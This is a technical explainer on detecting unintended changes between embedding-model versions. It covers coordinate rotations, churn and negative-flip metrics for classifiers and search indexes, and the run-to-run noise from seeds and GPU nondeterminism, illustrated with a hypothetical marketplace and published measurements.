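# Detecting unintended changes between model versions: embedding drift and regression testing

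## What changes when an embedding model is retrained, and why can it go unnoticed?

An embedding model, or encoder, is a machine-learning model that turns an input such as a sentence, an image or a customer's viewing history into an embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. Engineers train encoders so that similar inputs get similar vectors. Software that takes embeddings as input, in place of the raw inputs, is called a downstream system. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, lists search, classification, clustering and anomaly detection among the common uses.

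The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them: cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a·b is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction and does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

An online marketplace might use one encoder for two downstream systems, a search index and a classifier that flags prohibited goods. When a seller posts a listing, the encoder computes its embedding and the index stores it. When a shopper types a query, the encoder embeds the query, and the index returns the listings whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of a listing's embedding by a fixed weight, adds the results, and flags the listing if the sum is above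 zero. The company then retrains the encoder on fresh data and deploys the new version.

In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) drew on discussions with engineers at an e-commerce firm, a social media company and a Fortune 500 software company. Instability from retraining was among the engineers' largest and most neglected problems. They struggled to tell real changes in the world from artefacts of training, lost time hunting regressions (things the old version did correctly and the new one does wrongly), and had to spend more on retraining downstream models. Embeddings at the time were often simple tables with one vector per word, but the problem persists with larger encoders. In *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025) of Netflix describe a recommender model's embedding space as completely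 incompatible from one training run to the next.

### Coordinates, distances and outputs

Retraining can produce three kinds of change. A coordinate change alters the numbers in the vectors but leaves every distance and angle between items the same, just as rotating a map doesn't change the distances between towns. A distance change alters how close items are to each other. An output change alters what a downstream system produces, such as the order of search results or which listings are flagged.

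Retraining routinely changes an embedding model's coordinates. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traces these changes to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. For most encoders, the loss depends only on distances or dot products between embeddings, and rotating or reflecting the whole space changes neither. Training therefore doesn't fix the orientation, so two runs can learn the same relationships but orient the space differently.

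An example with four listings embedded in two dimensions shows the consequences. The classifier has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate. The new encoder outputs each old vector rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x).

| Listing | Prohibited? | Old embedding | Old score | New embedding | Score with old weights (1, 0) | Score with retrained weights (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
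| A | yes | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | yes | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | no | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| D | no | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | −0.6 |

All the cosines stay the same after retraining. The cosine between A and B is still 0, and the cosine between A and C is still −0.28. If the company embeds all listings and queries with the new encoder, shoppers see the same search results. However, the classifier with its old weights now misses A and wrongly flags D. It is right half the time, no better than chance, because the coordinate it depends on now holds information that it never used.

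A classifier trained afresh on the rotated vectors recovers completely. For any rotation Q, the dot product of Qw and Qx equals that of w and x, so every choice of weights on the old vectors has a twin on the new ones that gives the same scores. The twin also has the same length, so the common practice of penalising large weights does not upset the result. (A decision tree that splits on one coordinate at a time has no such guarantee.)

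If the vectors are not rotated but each vector's second coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, A becomes (0.8, 0.06) and B becomes (0.6, −0.08). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98, so two unrelated listings now appear as near-duplicates in the search index. The classifier with weights (1, 0) still gives the same scores.

The two downstream systems therefore tolerate different changes to the embeddings. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, sets out which transformations preserve distances and which preserve angles. The last column of the table below adds the effect on a linear classifier that keeps its old weights.

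| Change applied to every vector | Distances | Cosines | Old linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | can fail |
| Scaling all coordinates equally | all multiplied by one factor | same | same decisions if its threshold is zero |
| Adding a constant vector | same | generally change | all scores shift by one amount |
| Stretching some axes more than others | generally change | generally change | can fail |

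The changes in the first two rows don't affect cosine search over freshly computed embeddings, but those in the other two can cause errors. A retrained linear classifier with an adjustable threshold can compensate for all four.

Outputs can also change when the embeddings don't, such as when someone retrains the classifier on corrected labels. If both the classifier and the vectors it receives stay exactly the same, its outputs must too. Little more can be inferred without knowing how the embeddings are used. Klabunde and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for whole networks. If two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the difference, but networks with similar outputs may still have quite dissimilar representations.

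A trained network's internal vectors can change greatly without changing its output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses networks with two linear layers, where the first layer's output W₁x serves as the embedding and the second layer turns it into W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the final output the same for every input, however badly Q distorts the embedding. When the weights moved at random among equally good solutions, a linear decoder fitted to the middle layer at the start degraded rapidly, although the network's own output did not change. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues arranged the internal activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

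These examples are constructed, and ordinary training may produce less variation. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues proved that the solutions with the smallest weights are unique up to rotation and reflection, so two such solutions would differ only in their coordinates. How close a production encoder comes to this has to be measured.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that if two representations are equivalent for reconstructing the input, they are equivalent for every task that is a deterministic function of the input. This guarantee concerns the information in the vectors, so it holds fully for the rotated listings even though the old classifier gets half of them wrong.

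### Retraining the downstream systems, or leaving them as they were

The effect of a new encoder depends on whether the company also updates the downstream systems. If it retrains them on the new embeddings, which for a search index means embedding every stored item again, coordinate changes no longer matter, but changes in the distances between embeddings remain. If it leaves the downstream systems as they were, both kinds of change affect the outputs.

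Retraining everything takes a lot of computation. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard upgrade of a search index: re-encode the whole collection, build a second index beside the old one, validate it, switch the traffic over and retire the old index. With hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of accelerator time. Zielnicki and Hsiao give the example of an application that samples 10 million users a day and trains on the past three months of their embeddings. If the base model changed daily, the company would have to recompute some 900 million embeddings every day. Migrations can also be slow for organisational reasons. According to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), they often take months or even quarters because downstream models depend on particular embedding versions.

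In the marketplace, the team that wanted better search could easily rebuild the index while another team's prohibited-goods classifier keeps its old weights.

Much of the raw difference between versions may come from a change of coordinates. Zielnicki and Hsiao compared embeddings of the same users from recommender models trained on data two weeks apart. The average cosine between a user's old and new vectors was 0.013, about what two unrelated vectors would give. They then applied a linear map that keeps every user–item dot product, and so every recommendation, the same, and the average rose to 0.82. The remaining gap between 0.82 and 1 includes both real changes in what people watched and changes introduced by training, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

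Retraining the downstream systems does not guarantee that their outputs stay the same either. Leszczynski and colleagues trained a separate downstream model on each version of the embeddings and found that training the embeddings on 1% more data could change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task.

### Embedding drift and input drift

The term "embedding drift" can refer to a change in the data or a change in the embedding model. IBM's product documentation, *Embedding drift evaluation metric* (2025), defines it as the percentage of records that are outliers compared with baseline data. *Embedding Drift*, by the monitoring software vendor Arize, mostly gives examples of changes in data, such as blurry or cropped pictures and new terminology, but one item on its list concerns a new version of the model. In research on model upgrades, such as *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025), the term refers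 to differences between two versions of the embedding model.

Here embedding drift means a change in the embeddings of the same inputs between encoder versions. Input drift is a change in the data sent to an unchanged encoder. The marketplace has input drift when sellers post more Christmas decorations in November, and embedding drift when the company deploys a new encoder that gives yesterday's listings new vectors. Both often happen at once, since fresh data is a common reason for retraining. Running a fixed collection of inputs, called a reference set, through both encoders isolates embedding drift.

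Confusing the two can mislead a monitoring team. An outlier monitor whose baseline comes from the old encoder may raise an alarm over a harmless rotation, because ordinary listings now have vectors in unfamiliar places. If the team then recomputes the baseline with the new encoder, the alarm stops, but the frozen classifier is still broken.

### Why nothing raises an error

Embeddings from a new model version tend to have the same shape as the old ones, so mixing the two doesn't cause the crash that data of the wrong shape usually would. Google's two Gemini embedding models both output 3,072 numbers by default, but their embedding spaces are incompatible, and Google instructs customers who upgrade to re-embed all their existing data. Software that skipped this step would still compute cosines between old and new vectors, and every result would be a valid number between −1 and 1.

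Average scores may give no warning either, because they can rise. In one upgrade that Zhao and colleagues tested, replacing the encoder MiniLM with the stronger bge-base raised Recall@10, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results, from 0.8335 to 0.8805. A team that saw this figure would reasonably approve the release, but it covers only search and does not show which queries got worse. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) examined language classifiers item by item. Replacing BERT-base with BERT-large on a task of recognising paraphrased questions raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, although 2.82% of all test items went from right to wrong.

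A classifier's confidence can also stay the same when the embedding model changes. In the rotation example, the old classifier flags two of the four listings both before and after the update, and the average size of its scores is 0.7 both times. A dashboard that tracked the share of flagged listings and the mean confidence would show no change.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real text in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of online comments, then disturbed the embeddings of the test comments. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. This happened because a logistic classifier bases its confidence on the size of the score, and a disturbance can reverse the sign without making the score small.

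The experiment is weaker evidence about how often updates cause such failures, because Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift with random noise and artificial rotations instead of comparing two real versions of an encoder. They also equate the noise level at which the classifier failed, 0.02, with a rotation of about one degree. But their formula adds noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a length of about 0.6. For an embedding of length 1, that is a rotation of roughly 31 degrees.

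Software engineers' standard defence against regressions is a suite of test cases with required outputs that every new version must reproduce. This works because someone has specified the right answer for each case, so a single failure is a bug. It also helps that engineers can test a program's parts separately, and that the same source code normally behaves the same way when rebuilt.

None of this holds for learned models. Xie and colleagues argue that neural networks lack the functional decomposition that unit tests need. No line of code holds the rule for listing A, and a training step that improves the handling of other listings may change how the model handles this one. Any model is expected to get some inputs wrong, so one new failure does not show that something is wrong with the update. Even when Xie and colleagues changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices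 in training, some previously correct answers became wrong. A test suite that required every correct answer to stay correct would therefore reject practically every retrained model, while a threshold on average accuracy would have passed the BERT upgrade.

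## How is a change in downstream behaviour counted?

To count the changes between two versions, a team can run both on the same inputs, find the outputs that differ, and sort the differences into improvements and regressions.

### Churn and flips

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions give different predictions. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines it for classifiers as a probability over the inputs they will meet: churn(f₁, f₂) = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)). A team estimates it on a large sample and doesn't need to know the right answers. The marketplace could compute the churn of its prohibited-goods classifier on every listing it hosts.

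Churn does not reveal whether the changes were for the better. That takes labels, meaning the correct answers, which sort the items into four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | still right | negative flip |
| **Old version wrong** | positive flip | still wrong |

The term "negative flip" comes from image classification. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items. The positive flip rate is the same fraction for positive flips. Later work on reducing negative flips in classifiers, such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), keeps these definitions.

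A short derivation connects the two rates to accuracy. Let B be the share of items that both versions get right. The old version's correct answers are the items in B plus the negative flips, and the new version's are the items in B plus the positive flips:

- old accuracy = B + negative flip rate
- new accuracy = B + positive flip rate

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

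A steady score therefore shows only that the negative and positive flip rates are equal. If accuracy is 90% before and after an update, the negative flip rate can be anything from 0 to 10%, reaching 10% when all of the new version's errors fall on items that the old version got right. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) derives the same identity and illustrates it with two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy, although one breaks one item in ten and the other breaks three in ten.

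Cormier and colleagues give an example in which accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. In the best case, the new classifier keeps all the old correct answers and corrects another 1% of items, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it corrects all of the old classifier's errors (10% of items) but makes new errors on 9% of items, all of which the old one got right, so churn is 19%. With only two classes, every changed prediction either fixes an error or introduces one (a negative flip), so churn equals twice the negative flip rate plus the gain in accuracy. In this example, a negative flip rate of 4% would mean churn of 2 × 4% + 1% = 9%.

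With more than two classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another. If the marketplace sorts listings into categories, a garden hose might move from "toys" to "kitchenware". Neither flip rate counts this change, but churn does. Yan and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-152 twice from different starting weights. Both networks were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Yan and colleagues put the negative flip rate at half of that, 5.2%. Because the accuracies are equal, there must be as many positive flips as negative ones, but the true rate is lower if the 10.4% includes images that both networks got wrong in different ways.

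The identity also saves labelling work. An item whose prediction did not change cannot be a flip, so its label affects neither rate nor the difference in accuracy. According to Cormier and colleagues, practitioners often run both classifiers on as many as a billion unlabelled examples and label only those on which the two disagree. A fixed test set can contain too few disagreements. If a change affects 0.1% of inputs, a test set of 10,000 items contains about ten disagreements, and at least nine would have to be improvements to establish statistically that the new version is better.

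### Which items to divide by

Published negative flip rates use different denominators. Xie and colleagues, like Yan and colleagues, divide by all test items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right. Dividing the first rate by the old model's accuracy gives the second. In one of Xie and colleagues' measurements, the old classifier was 83.82% accurate and 3.56% of all items were negative flips, so the rate among items the old classifier got right was 3.56 / 83.82 = 4.25%.

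Two further versions correct for the fact that an accurate new model has few errors of any kind. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, divide the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate. The result is the share of present errors that staying with the old model would have avoided. Yan and colleagues' relative rate divides by the old accuracy times the new error rate, which is how many negative flips two models would produce if their errors were independent of each other. For the update just mentioned, after which the new classifier was 83.55% accurate, the four denominators give:

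| Negative flips as a share of | Result |
|---|---|
| all test items | 3.56% |
| items the old version got right | 4.25% |
| the new version's errors | 21.6% |
| the flips expected from independent errors | 25.8% |

The first two figures differ widely when the old system was often wrong. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) replaced BM25, a formula that ranks documents by matching keywords, with neural search models. On Natural Questions, a collection of 3,452 search queries, BM25 put a relevant passage first for only 517. The embedding model BGE-large failed to do so for 194 of those. That is 5.6% of all queries, but users who relied on the queries that had worked would see 37.5% of them fail.

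The rate of negative flips also depends on whether sentences or words are counted. When Cai and colleagues replaced one grammatical parser with another of a different design, negative flips occurred in 3.84% of sentences and 2.14% of words. But they made up a smaller share of the new parser's errors when counted by sentence (11%) than by word (26%), because the new parser got about a third of all sentences at least partly wrong.

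Here "negative flip rate" means a share of all test items unless another denominator stands beside it.

### How many flips do ordinary updates cause?

Xie and colleagues measured negative flips on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. For each task they fine-tuned BERT-base, meaning that they trained this already trained language model further on the task's labelled examples. The resulting classifier was the old version. They then replaced it with one of five others:

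- BERT-base again, with a different seed
- BERT-large, which has about three times as many parameters
- RoBERTa-base, which differs in how its developers pre-trained it
- ELECTRA-base, which has a different pre-training objective
- ALBERT-base, which has a different architecture

They compared the versions on each task's development set, which holds labelled examples kept apart from the training data, and averaged the results over five seeds. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate, for four of the tasks. The model has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing in QQP and MRPC, and whether one text follows from another in MNLI and RTE.

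| New version | QQP (40,000 items) | MNLI (9,800) | MRPC (400) | RTE (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, new seed | −0.20 / 2.32% | −0.27 / 3.56% | 0.00 / 4.17% | −3.97 / 11.43% |
| BERT-large | +0.35 / 2.82% | +2.28 / 3.95% | +1.72 / 5.88% | −0.72 / 12.27% |
| RoBERTa-base | +0.49 / 1.98% | +3.76 / 2.64% | +3.19 / 4.66% | −3.98 / 13.1% |
| ELECTRA-base | +0.59 / 3.20% | +5.05 / 3.50% | 0.00 / 5.39% | +5.77 / 7.58% |
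| ALBERT-base | −0.03 / 3.78% | +1.44 / 5.22% | +0.24 / 6.86% | +7.58 / 9.03% |

By the accuracy identity, the positive flips equal the accuracy gain plus the negative flips in the table. For the switch to BERT-large on QQP, that is 0.35 + 2.82 = 3.17% of the items. On about 40,000 question pairs, about 1,270 answers became right and 1,130 became wrong, a net gain of about 140. On MRPC, the switch to ELECTRA left accuracy at 86.03%, but 5.39% of the pairs flipped each way, so more than one answer in ten changed.

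Xie and colleagues state in their text that the maximum is 3.56% when only the seed changes, but their tables show 4.17% on MRPC and 11.43% on RTE. The RTE figure is the least reliable because it amounts to only about 30 items. Accuracy on RTE also fell by almost four points, so the change isn't purely a reshuffling of errors.

Xie and colleagues conclude that changes of architecture or pre-training objective tend to cause more regressions than changes of size or seed. ALBERT fits this pattern, with the highest regression rate on three of the four tasks. RoBERTa does not fit it on QQP and MNLI, where it caused fewer negative flips than retraining BERT-base with a new seed. One reason may be that RoBERTa was more accurate, and so made fewer errors that could count as negative flips.

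These rates describe classifiers in which fine-tuning changed the encoder and the final classification layer together. They do not apply to a frozen classifier given embeddings from a new encoder. In the rotation example, half of all items were negative flips.

### Counting changes in search results

A search index returns a ranked list instead of a single prediction, so a team first has to decide what counts as a success. Irankhah and Arif count a query as served if at least one relevant passage appears among the first k results. Each query then falls into one of the same four groups as for a classifier: preserved, fixed, broken or unchanged failure. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines a negative flip in image search as a query that the old model answered correctly but that fails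 during the upgrade.

On Natural Questions with k = 10, replacing BM25 with the embedding model E5 fixed 1,422 queries and broke 63, raising the number of served queries from 1,600 to 2,959. Every replacement Irankhah and Arif tried served more queries than BM25 but also broke some. Adjusting a single parameter of BM25 broke 20 or 23 of the 1,600. The same method of counting applies to routine updates, but the rates may not, because moving from keyword matching to a neural model is a bigger change than retraining an encoder.

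The results depend heavily on the definition of success. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from more than one passage, success could mean finding just one relevant passage in the first ten results. By that definition, the replacements broke 1.9–2.4% of the queries on which BM25 had succeeded. When success required all the relevant passages, they broke 12.3–17.3%. Incomplete labels can also distort the count, because a query looks broken if the new model finds a good passage that no annotator judged.

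A query's results can also get much worse without the query changing from a success to a failure. Suppose five listings are relevant to a query, and the old index returned all five in its first ten results but the new index returns only one. The query still counts as a success, but its Recall@10 has dropped from 1 to 0.2. The per-query change in Recall@k captures this drop. Its average over all queries equals the change in mean Recall@k, so gains and losses cancel, just as flips do. It is more useful to count gains and losses separately, for example by reporting the share of queries whose Recall@k fell by more than 0.2.

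Other measures need no labels. The overlap of the top k results is the number of items that appear in both versions' first k results, divided by k. A low overlap shows that shoppers will see different listings, but not whether those listings are worse. The loss can be serious even when overlap is high, if the one listing that dropped out was the one the shopper wanted. Overlap also doesn't depend on order, so it is still 1 if the new index returns the same ten listings in reverse. To capture changes in order, a team can measure rank changes, for example by counting the queries whose old first result no longer appears in the first ten.

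Some downstream systems compare a similarity score with a fixed threshold instead of ranking. The marketplace might merge two listings as duplicates whenever their cosine exceeds 0.95. If a new encoder raised every cosine by 0.04, the search results would keep their order, so overlap and recall would not change. But every pair that used to score between 0.91 and 0.95 would now count as a duplicate. The share of pairs that cross the threshold is the merging system's churn, and labels for those pairs separate it into positive and negative flips.

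| Measure | Needs labels? | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | no | whether the new predictions are better |
| Negative and positive flip rates | yes | moves from one wrong answer to another |
| Queries fixed and broken at depth k | yes | losses that leave one relevant result |
| Per-query change in Recall@k | yes | reordering within the first k |
| Overlap of the top k | no | reordering, and the value of what was lost |
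| Large rank changes | no | whether the item deserved its old rank |
| Scores crossing a threshold | no | shifts that stop short of the threshold |

If another model reads the search results, a broken query does not always lead to a worse final answer. Irankhah and Arif passed the first ten HotpotQA passages to a language model that answered the questions. Of the 143 queries that BGE-large had broken, only 24 went from a right answer to a wrong one. The language model had already answered the other 119 wrongly with BM25's passages, so every answer that had been right became wrong. The count of broken queries overstated the immediate damage mainly because the rest of the pipeline was weak.

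### Where the flips fall

An overall negative flip rate doesn't show which kinds of input got worse. Suppose the marketplace tests its classifier on 10,000 listings, 200 of them prohibited, and finds a negative flip rate of 1%, or 100 listings. If the flips are spread evenly, about two prohibited listings now get through. If all 100 flips are on prohibited listings, half of the prohibited listings now get through. Positive flips among the permitted listings could keep overall accuracy the same in both cases.

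In their study of malware detectors, Ghiani and colleagues look at malicious apps separately. After updates, the detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously caught. Attackers often reuse old malware with slight modifications, so the missed malware is still a threat, and better recognition of harmless apps doesn't make up for missing it.

Separating the old version's secure successes from its narrow ones also helps. On HotpotQA, BGE-large broke 1.5% of the queries for which BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first, but 7.6% of those for which the first relevant passage had ranked between sixth and tenth. Sheng and Lu tested the same idea on language model updates. They paired items that had flipped with items that had stayed right, and measured how often the old model had been less confident about the flipped one. Chance would give 50%. Across five updates within model families,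 the rate was 74–84% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, but only 44–64% on the programming test HumanEval. Negative flips are therefore partly borderline cases, though on some tasks they hardly are.

Splitting by behaviour means grouping test cases by the skill they require. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, provide a method for this called CheckList. Its users list the capabilities that a language task calls for, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events, and write up to three types of test for each:

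- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled cases, often generated from a template.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the output one way, such as adding "You are lame", which should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

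The last two types work on unlabelled text because they compare a model's outputs on the original and edited versions. The same comparison can be used for a search index. A small typing error in a query should leave most of the top ten results in place, and a team can check whether the new encoder tolerates such errors as well as the old one did.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base classifiers trained on QQP, which were 91.1% and 91.3% accurate. BERT failed every case that required distinguishing life before taking up a profession from life after it, while RoBERTa failed none. On pairs such as "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", BERT failed 65.8% of cases and RoBERTa 98.6%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa would therefore raise accuracy by 0.2 points but, by the accuracy identity, cause negative flips on at least 32.8% of these active–passive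 pairs.

Xie and colleagues used CheckList to count negative flips directly, with 500 cases per test, when BERT-large replaced BERT-base as a paraphrase classifier. Four of their ten tests show how uneven the results were:

| Edit to the sentence | Old version's failures | Negative flips, one seed | Negative flips, average of five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | 0.0% | 42.3% | 77.0% |
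| Turn a sentence about two people from active to passive | 0.1% | 90.0% | 95.5% |
| Add a word that keeps the meaning | 0.0% | 13.8% | 59.5% |
| Swap "before" and "after" | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last row shows zero only because the old version failed every case, so no case could go from pass to fail. The last two columns differ in the third row because, as Xie and colleagues observed, a model tends to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, since they share a template. Five hundred such cases therefore carry far less information than 500 independent ones, and the result for a single seed can be badly misleading. The percentages also don't estimate how often users will meet a regression, which depends as well on how common such sentences are in real traffic.

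## How much do two runs of the same training differ?

If the marketplace trained its encoder and classifier again on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, some listings would still get different predictions. A model retrained this way is a same-recipe rerun, and the amount of difference between such reruns is the noise floor. Each measure has its own noise floor, so accuracy can be steady from run to run while churn is high. If an update has a negative flip rate of 3%, the team can't tell whether that is more than noise until it knows the rate a rerun would produce.

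Much of the detailed evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers can afford to train small ones hundreds or thousands of times.

### Where the randomness comes from

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the main sources:

- Training starts from random initial weights.
- The software shuffles the training examples and processes them in small batches, so the data order varies.
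- Data augmentation alters examples at random, for instance by cropping or flipping images, to get more variety from the same data.
- Dropout and similar methods switch off random parts of the network during training, which discourages it from relying too heavily on any one part.
- Low-level numerical operations can give slightly different results each time. Computers round the result of every addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions, and graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

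A seed controls the first four sources but not the last. In one test of cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU operations, Summers and Dinneen found that repeating a single operation changed its output by only 0.003%. Engineers can switch this variation off, but doing so slows the operations by about 15%.

Such tiny differences grow during training. For *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained an image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Every run used the same initial weights and data order. The five models made identical predictions when trained on CPUs, but on GPUs their weights diverged within 100 training steps, and the finished models had a churn of 3.7%. Churn was about 8% when the initial weights and data order varied too.

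A fixed seed is even less of a guarantee of identical results when the hardware changes. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports four training runs of a reranker, a model that reorders search results. Three runs used the same seed but different GPU hardware and batch settings. On a collection of news searches, they scored 0.510, 0.516 and 0.515 on nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1. The fourth run used a different seed and scored 0.512, which is within the range of the other three.

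### A change of one bit

To compare the sources, Summers and Dinneen varied each one while holding the others fixed. For each source, they trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, 100 times on CIFAR-10, reaching about 90% accuracy. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 100 runs, in percentage points, and the average churn between pairs of runs.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy | Churn |
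|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN operations | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing any one of the four sources of variation produced nearly as much difference between runs as changing all four, so their effects do not simply add up. The same happened with a small language model that predicts the next word. Pairs of runs disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the initial weights varied, 17.3% when only dropout and related operations did, and 17.4% when everything varied.

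The experiment in the last row of the table explains this result. For each run, Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one case, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after the first pass through the training data, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third. Both networks ended up about 90% accurate. Training amplifies even tiny differences in the weights, so each source of randomness causes about the same variation.

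Any real update, such as adding a week of new listings, changes the weights by much more than one bit. A comparison of versions would therefore include chance differences even if the marketplace trained both with the same seed on fully deterministic hardware.

Linear models vary much less between runs. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a linear classifier's initial weights, none of its test predictions changed. With a single hidden layer added, accuracy varied again, with a standard deviation of up to 0.28 points. The marketplace should therefore see almost no run-to-run noise if it retrains only its linear classifier, on unchanged embeddings, but retraining the encoder would introduce noise. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found a similar difference in text classification, where older statistical methods gave consistent results,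 but the scores of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current text encoders, varied so much that even their first decimal place was often uncertain.

The one-bit result depends on how long training lasts. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment by multiplying a single initial weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, networks that differed only in this way disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. After short training, the rates were 7.0–7.5% for networks that differed in one weight and about 8.5% for those with different seeds. Training length may also explain why Bhojanapalli and colleagues, unlike Summers and Dinneen, found that fixing the initial weights alone cut churn from about 8% to 5.7%.

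Fine-tuning is often short, so a rerun with the same seed may understate the noise floor. *LODESTAR* (2026) reports an example from a question-answering system trained for 300 steps. Rerunning the training with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010, while runs with three different data seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054. The 0.0010 change comes from one pair of runs, but the direction of the gap fits Jordan's results.

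### Why accuracy holds steady while predictions change

In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy varied by about 0.2 points although one prediction in ten changed. Jordan's main experiment shows how accuracy can vary so little when many predictions change. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for four lengths of time, with 60,000 runs for each. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.87 points for untrained networks, 0.56 after 4 passes through the data, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64.

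Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test item i wrong. In any one run, the item adds either 0 or 1 to the number of errors, and the variance of that contribution is εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). The variance is zero if every run gets the item right or every run gets it wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half the runs get it wrong. If errors on different items are independent, the variances add up. Dividing the number of errors by the number of items, n, turns it into an error rate and divides the variance by n²:

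variance of the error rate = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the longest training, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Jordan also checked directly whether errors on different test images are independent. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of almost 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from the prediction by more than two percentage points.

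The same reasoning connects accuracy to item-level changes. One of two independent runs gets item i right and the other gets it wrong with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If d is the average of this probability over all items, the formula becomes

variance of the error rate = d / 2n

Suppose the marketplace tests its search index on 10,000 queries. Of these, 2,000 each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding in any rerun, and the other 8,000 always have the same outcome. Two reruns will then differ on about 1,000 queries, or 10%. But the standard deviation of the success rate is only √(0.1 / 20,000), or 0.22 points, because most of the gains and losses cancel. A larger test set makes the success rate more repeatable, but not the individual results. With a million queries of the same kind, the standard deviation would fall to 0.02 points, but two reruns would still differ on about 10% of the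 queries.

Summers and Dinneen saw this on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes. Across 20 runs of an 18-layer network, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.10 points, but pairs of runs disagreed on 20.7% of the images.

Jordan's paper also includes a proof of a theorem by Jiang and colleagues (2021) that gives a rough noise floor for churn without a second run. The theorem requires the runs to be calibrated as a group. For example, of the images that 30–40% of runs classify as cats, 30–40% must really be cats. The expected churn between two runs then equals the error rate. The experiments by Summers and Dinneen and by Bhojanapalli and colleagues allow a comparison:

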